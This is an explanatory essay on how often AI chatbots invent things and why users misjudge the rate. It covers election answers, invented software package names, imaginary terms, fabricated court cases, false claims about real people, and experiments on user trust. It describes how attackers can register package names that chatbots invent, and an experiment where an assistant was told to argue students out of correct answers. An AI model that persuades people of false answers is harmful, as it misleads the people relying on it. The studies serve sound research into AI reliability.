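In the same test, 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. One of Forum AI's experts wrote in their newsletter, Anchor Change, that people use chatbots to check facts and that the tools get it wrong "nearly every time". If that refers to the 90%, it is misleading, because an answer could fail this test even if all its facts were correct.

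NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already circulating. The chatbots repeated them 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, a rise The Next Web reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share of answers that correctly rejected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. A user could therefore have found the chatbots more knowledgeable in 2025 even though they repeated false claims almost twice as often.

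### Software packages that don't exist

Invention is easier to measure in code. A package is a ready-made piece of software that programmers can download from a public registry with a single command. When a chatbot recommends a package, anyone can check whether its name is in the registry.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put almost 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov published the study in May and corrected its results in November after checking the package names in the answers against the live registries for the programming languages Python and JavaScript. A name counted as invented if two different methods failed to find it on two separate occasions, or if someone had registered it only after the model suggested it.

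The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The share of answers with at least one invented package ranged from 2.15% to 3.39%, and GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate by this measure. It refused or gave no usable code on 31.5% of the questions.

Churilov reused the questions from a study of 2024 models, in which the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59% of the packages it recommended. The best result therefore barely changed in two years. The comparison may even favor the newer models, because Churilov's November corrections removed false alarms and lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, while the 2024 figure probably still includes some false alarms of the same kind. On the other hand, two of the five newer models were small, cheap versions, and none could look up a package before recommending it.

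An invented package name usually produces an error message when the programmer tries to install it. But anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker registers one that chatbots tend to suggest and uploads harmful code under that name, the next programmer who follows the suggestion will install that code. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' chatbots.

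This seems to be rare so far. Of the 2,282 names the models had invented, people registered 25 within about six months and used at least one for malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware the registries had already removed.

### Questions about imaginary things

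Researchers can also be sure that an answer is invented if they made up the subject themselves. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 imaginary terms and names, such as "pericline circuit" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the model did not abstain.

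The six models that answered the full set are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or 2024. Gemma 3 12B had the highest hallucination rate, at 73.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, at 7.3%. But Llama also abstained fairly often on real things. On average, the six models failed to abstain on 16.2% of questions about whether something existed and 33.4% of questions about what it meant, so they were more likely to make something up when the question assumed the thing was real.

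These averages can't tell us much about the chatbots that people use in late 2026. Jung and Gonen also tried some of Google's commercial models on smaller sets of about 1,000 terms and 1,000 names, with these hallucination rates:

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this imaginary term exist? | 3.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| What does this imaginary term mean? | 33.2% | 37.0% | 41.6% |
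| Does this imaginary event, work or place exist? | 10.4% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| What does this imaginary name refer to? | 31.7% | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| What is the date of this imaginary event, work or place? | 37.8% | 10.8% | 14.3% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash was worse than 2.5 Flash on every type of question about terms, but better on every type about names. I would give the results on names more weight, because guessing what "pericline circuit" means from its two words is a milder fault than giving the date of a festival that never took place.

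Abstaining didn't always stop models from making things up, either. The researchers checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false claims in 11 of them. One small model called the imaginary "Delta Air train crash" little known, then invented a collision at Los Angeles airport.

Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain correctly when they can search the web, probably because the search finds nothing. They also found that models treat imaginary things much like rare real ones (abstention rates correlated at 0.78) and less like common ones (0.31). The test is therefore a better guide to questions about a little-known game designer than to those about Horii.

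### Invented court cases

Since at least 2023, lawyers have been caught citing court cases that a chatbot made up. That year, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over six such cases. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) cite a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 on questions about federal court cases. They accept that models have improved enormously since then, but note that AI hallucinations were still appearing in prominent law firms' filings in April 2026.

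The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had passed 500 cases worldwide by the end of 2025, and the total must be higher by now. It can't provide an error rate, because it lists only the inventions that someone noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI. For scale, Lou and Shin put the number of civil cases in American state courts at about 20 million a year. The database's count could keep rising even as chatbots improve, because more people use them.

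About three quarters of those state cases involve at least one person without a lawyer. Lou and Shin worry that such people will leave out facts that matter, and that the chatbot will fill them in. In a 2025 study they cite, models that received incomplete instructions silently assumed the missing details 41.1% of the time. A tenant who forgets to mention when the lease ended might get advice that depends on a date the chatbot assumed. General tests of factual knowledge don't measure this kind of invention, because the missing fact is about the user.

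### False claims about named people

False claims about real people are the errors most similar to the one in Horii's anecdote, though those that lead to legal action are far more damaging than the label "a Nintendo employee".

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge didn't doubt that the claim was false, but Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had not believed the claim. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI or any harm that the law could compensate.

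Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. By then ChatGPT could search the web for information about people, and it had stopped repeating the story. The outcome of the complaint is unclear.

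The American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol. They settled that August. All these disputes involve chatbots from 2023 to early 2025, and a handful of lawsuits can't show how often newer ones produce such false claims.

### Where errors have fallen

The clearest improvement is in ChatGPT's answers to voters, at least on the questions that States United asked. Models whose weights anyone can download have also become much better at naming real packages. In 2024 they invented 21.7% of their packages on average, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only such model in Churilov's test, invented 4.8%. (Some of that gap arises because the 2024 average included weaker models.)

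The best commercial models show no such progress on package names, nor do Google's Flash models on imaginary terms. In both tests the models had to answer from memory. ChatGPT gave the voters an average of about ten links per answer, and the false story about Holmen disappeared once ChatGPT could search, which fits the search experiments described earlier.

Most of these results are old. The broadcasters tested chatbots from mid-2025, Churilov tested those from April 2026, and the newest model in PhantomBench is Gemini 3.6 Flash. None of them tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which might do much better. The midterm test is the most recent, but Gardner names only the products, not the models behind them. In October 2026, two months after Horii's remark appeared in English, about one in seven answers on how to vote was still wrong or out of date.

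## What a user can tell from their own experience

Horii caught the Nintendo error at once because he was asking about himself. But as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people usually ask chatbots about things they don't already know, which makes mistakes hard to spot.

Even people who know a subject well can miss details that an AI has made up. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) had ten scientists judge an AI system's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. The system ran on Mixtral, an older open model, and often invented parts of references, such as author names and page numbers. Only one scientist noticed this unprompted, and only because the system had got the scientist's own name wrong. When the researchers then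 gave the scientists a list of error types, at least five found invented reference details (the paper's table gives eight).

### Errors made and errors noticed

What a user sees depends on two things:

errors noticed = errors made × chance of noticing an error

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and the user notices one in five of those errors. The user would then see errors in 1% of answers, and could honestly report that the chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time.

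A fall in noticed errors is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose an old chatbot got 20% of answers wrong and the user noticed half of those errors, so they saw mistakes in 10% of answers. A new one gets 10% wrong, but its mistakes are subtler and the user notices only one in ten, so they see mistakes in 1% of answers. The new chatbot seems ten times better to the user, although its error rate has only halved.

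### What a clean record proves

A user can get around this problem by checking every answer, but they would have to check many to show that errors are rare. If a chatbot gets a share p of its answers wrong, the chance that n answers in a row are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time will give 30 correct answers in a row about 21% of the time, so such a run is weak evidence against a 5% error rate. At a 10% error rate, it happens only about 4% of the time.

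If a user checks n answers and finds no errors, the chatbot's true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That means a chatbot with a higher rate would get all n answers right less than 5% of the time. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) If the user finds one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes that the user would have caught any error. For a user who notices only one in five, the limit is five times as high:

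| Answers with no error found | Limit if the user checked them all | Limit if the user notices one error in five |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 50% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

If Horii's "hardly ever" meant that AI makes something up in one answer in a thousand, he would need to check about 3,000 answers and find nothing made up to support his claim. At ten answers a day, that would take him about 300 days.

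The answers a user checks also have to be typical of the ones that matter. Three hundred correct answers about cooking don't show how accurate the same chatbot is about medicines. Even within one subject, a user who checks only the answers that are easy to check won't know how accurate the rest are.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Few people check every answer, so it matters a lot whether wrong answers look wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 122 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, with the model's explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. People rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 75–78% on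 the same measure, so the explanations were leaving out useful information about which answers were doubtful.

Another 179 people saw explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People judged better when the wording matched the model's internal probability, for instance when a doubtful answer began "I am not sure".

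These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50–63% of the questions correctly, a far lower rate than a current chatbot achieves on everyday questions. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent commercial models are still, on average, more confident in their answers than their accuracy justifies.

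Wrong answers can also leave people worse off than having no AI. In *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave people reasoning problems that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sometimes right and sometimes confidently wrong. Compared with people who had no chatbot, users were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

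In the experiment described in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, 359 people followed the chatbot's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. So they noticed problems with some of the wrong advice, but followed most of it.

In an experiment with 863 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice said "I don't know" less often and got fewer questions right. Their accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than without advice, or about 11 points lower when accuracy carried stakes.

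### Experience needs feedback

Jones and colleagues tested whether experience teaches people how far to trust an assistant. Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science and probability, and then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. In one experiment, with 420 students, the assistant argued for the right answer in either all or none of each student's first four discussions. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure about. Some students received a one-line hint instead of a discussion.

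Among participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion, the previously reliable assistant talked 67% out of their right answer, and the unreliable one 21%. Among those who never learned the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the students had little confidence in their answers to the last question. On that question, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%.

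This is a harsh test, because the researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and the students had only four discussions to judge it by. Horii's claim was about how often AI is wrong, not about whether to rely on it, and the students did better at judging that. They rated how often the assistant had been wrong, using a scale from 1 to 7. With feedback, the average ratings were 3.0 for an assistant that had been right in all of the first four discussions, 4.6 for one that had been right in half and 5.6 for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback they were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0, so the students could still tell that a bad assistant was worse, but not whether it was wrong half the time or every time.

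A user can see within seconds that a program crashes, but career advice may take years to turn out badly, and even then the user can't be sure that the advice was to blame.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The chance of noticing an error can change as chatbots improve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed just 28 of 71 of these defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

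In two other tasks the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have made them relax. These numbers are small, though, and overall they caught about the same share of hidden defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

Research on other kinds of checking suggests the same. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes how people looking for something, such as abnormal cells in blood samples, miss it more often when it is rare than when it is common. If the same is true of chatbot errors, both numbers in the formula fall as chatbots improve, so the number of errors users notice falls faster than the number chatbots make.

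Horii may also overestimate the improvement because he remembers the Nintendo answer. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which mistakes on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than mistakes on hard ones did. Who employs him is a very easy question for Horii, so he may have underestimated the older chatbot after one silly answer. A newer one that avoids silly answers would then seem better than it is.

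### How often people check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment in which 199 people were given six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. A browser extension logged which web pages they opened. For all six questions, 82 people opened pages other than AI tools, while 63 did so for none. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person, since people were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less. The group may not be typical, because everyone in it had agreed to install tracking software.

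Opening more ordinary web pages didn't make people more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree. When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt familiar with the topic did worse than others. Horii knew the answer, and feeling familiar with a topic is a poor substitute for that.

Few people say they check everything AI tells them. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026), a press release about the company's own survey of 2,127 US adults, reports that 78.5% had made a real-life decision based on information from AI, but only 17% consistently checked the answers. Q923 Radio, apparently citing the same survey, reports that about 12% of AI users rarely or never checked, and 46% looked at the sources that AI tools cite. Daily users were slightly less likely than others to check every time, at 14%.

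Users also differ in how often they notice AI errors. Among Britons who use AI to find facts, 23% said they came across wrong or made-up answers very or fairly often, while 17% had never noticed one, according to YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*. Among daily users, the figures were 33% and 11%. Daily users read more answers, so they would see more errors even if the error rate were the same for everyone.

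YouGov also found that people who often noticed errors trusted AI less. Seeing errors probably reduces trust, but the results of Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who already trust a chatbot also find fewer errors because they check less. Someone like Horii, who likes AI and rarely sees it invent anything, could have come to trust it after seeing few errors, or could have missed errors because he trusted it and checked less.

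### What a regular user can still notice

A regular user has one advantage over a benchmark because they see how the AI answers their own questions. No published test consists of the questions a Japanese game designer asks while working on a plot. Martin-Boyle and colleagues argue that automated tests miss problems that matter to experts. For example, when their system described how a set of microphones was tested, the scientist who knew the work saw that it had left out the main test and so got the sequence wrong. The AI developer reviewing the same answer noted only that it lacked detail and crucial information.

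A user can also notice a real improvement without knowing the error rate. Suppose someone used to notice errors in 4% of answers and now notices them in 1%. If their questions are about as hard as before and their chance of noticing an error hasn't changed, the chatbot makes a quarter as many errors, whether that chance is one in two or one in twenty. Neither condition is certain to hold over several years, but a large enough drop would be hard to explain any other way.

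Yazan and colleagues found such an improvement by accident. They had planned to build their experiment from questions that earlier chatbots had answered badly, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

Anyone can try this with their own old questions, as Horii could with the one about his employer. But repeating only the questions that a chatbot once got wrong would exaggerate the progress, because chatbots vary their answers and the old one would have got some of those questions right on a second try. A fairer test would also include questions that the old chatbot got right, to see whether the new one gets any of them wrong.
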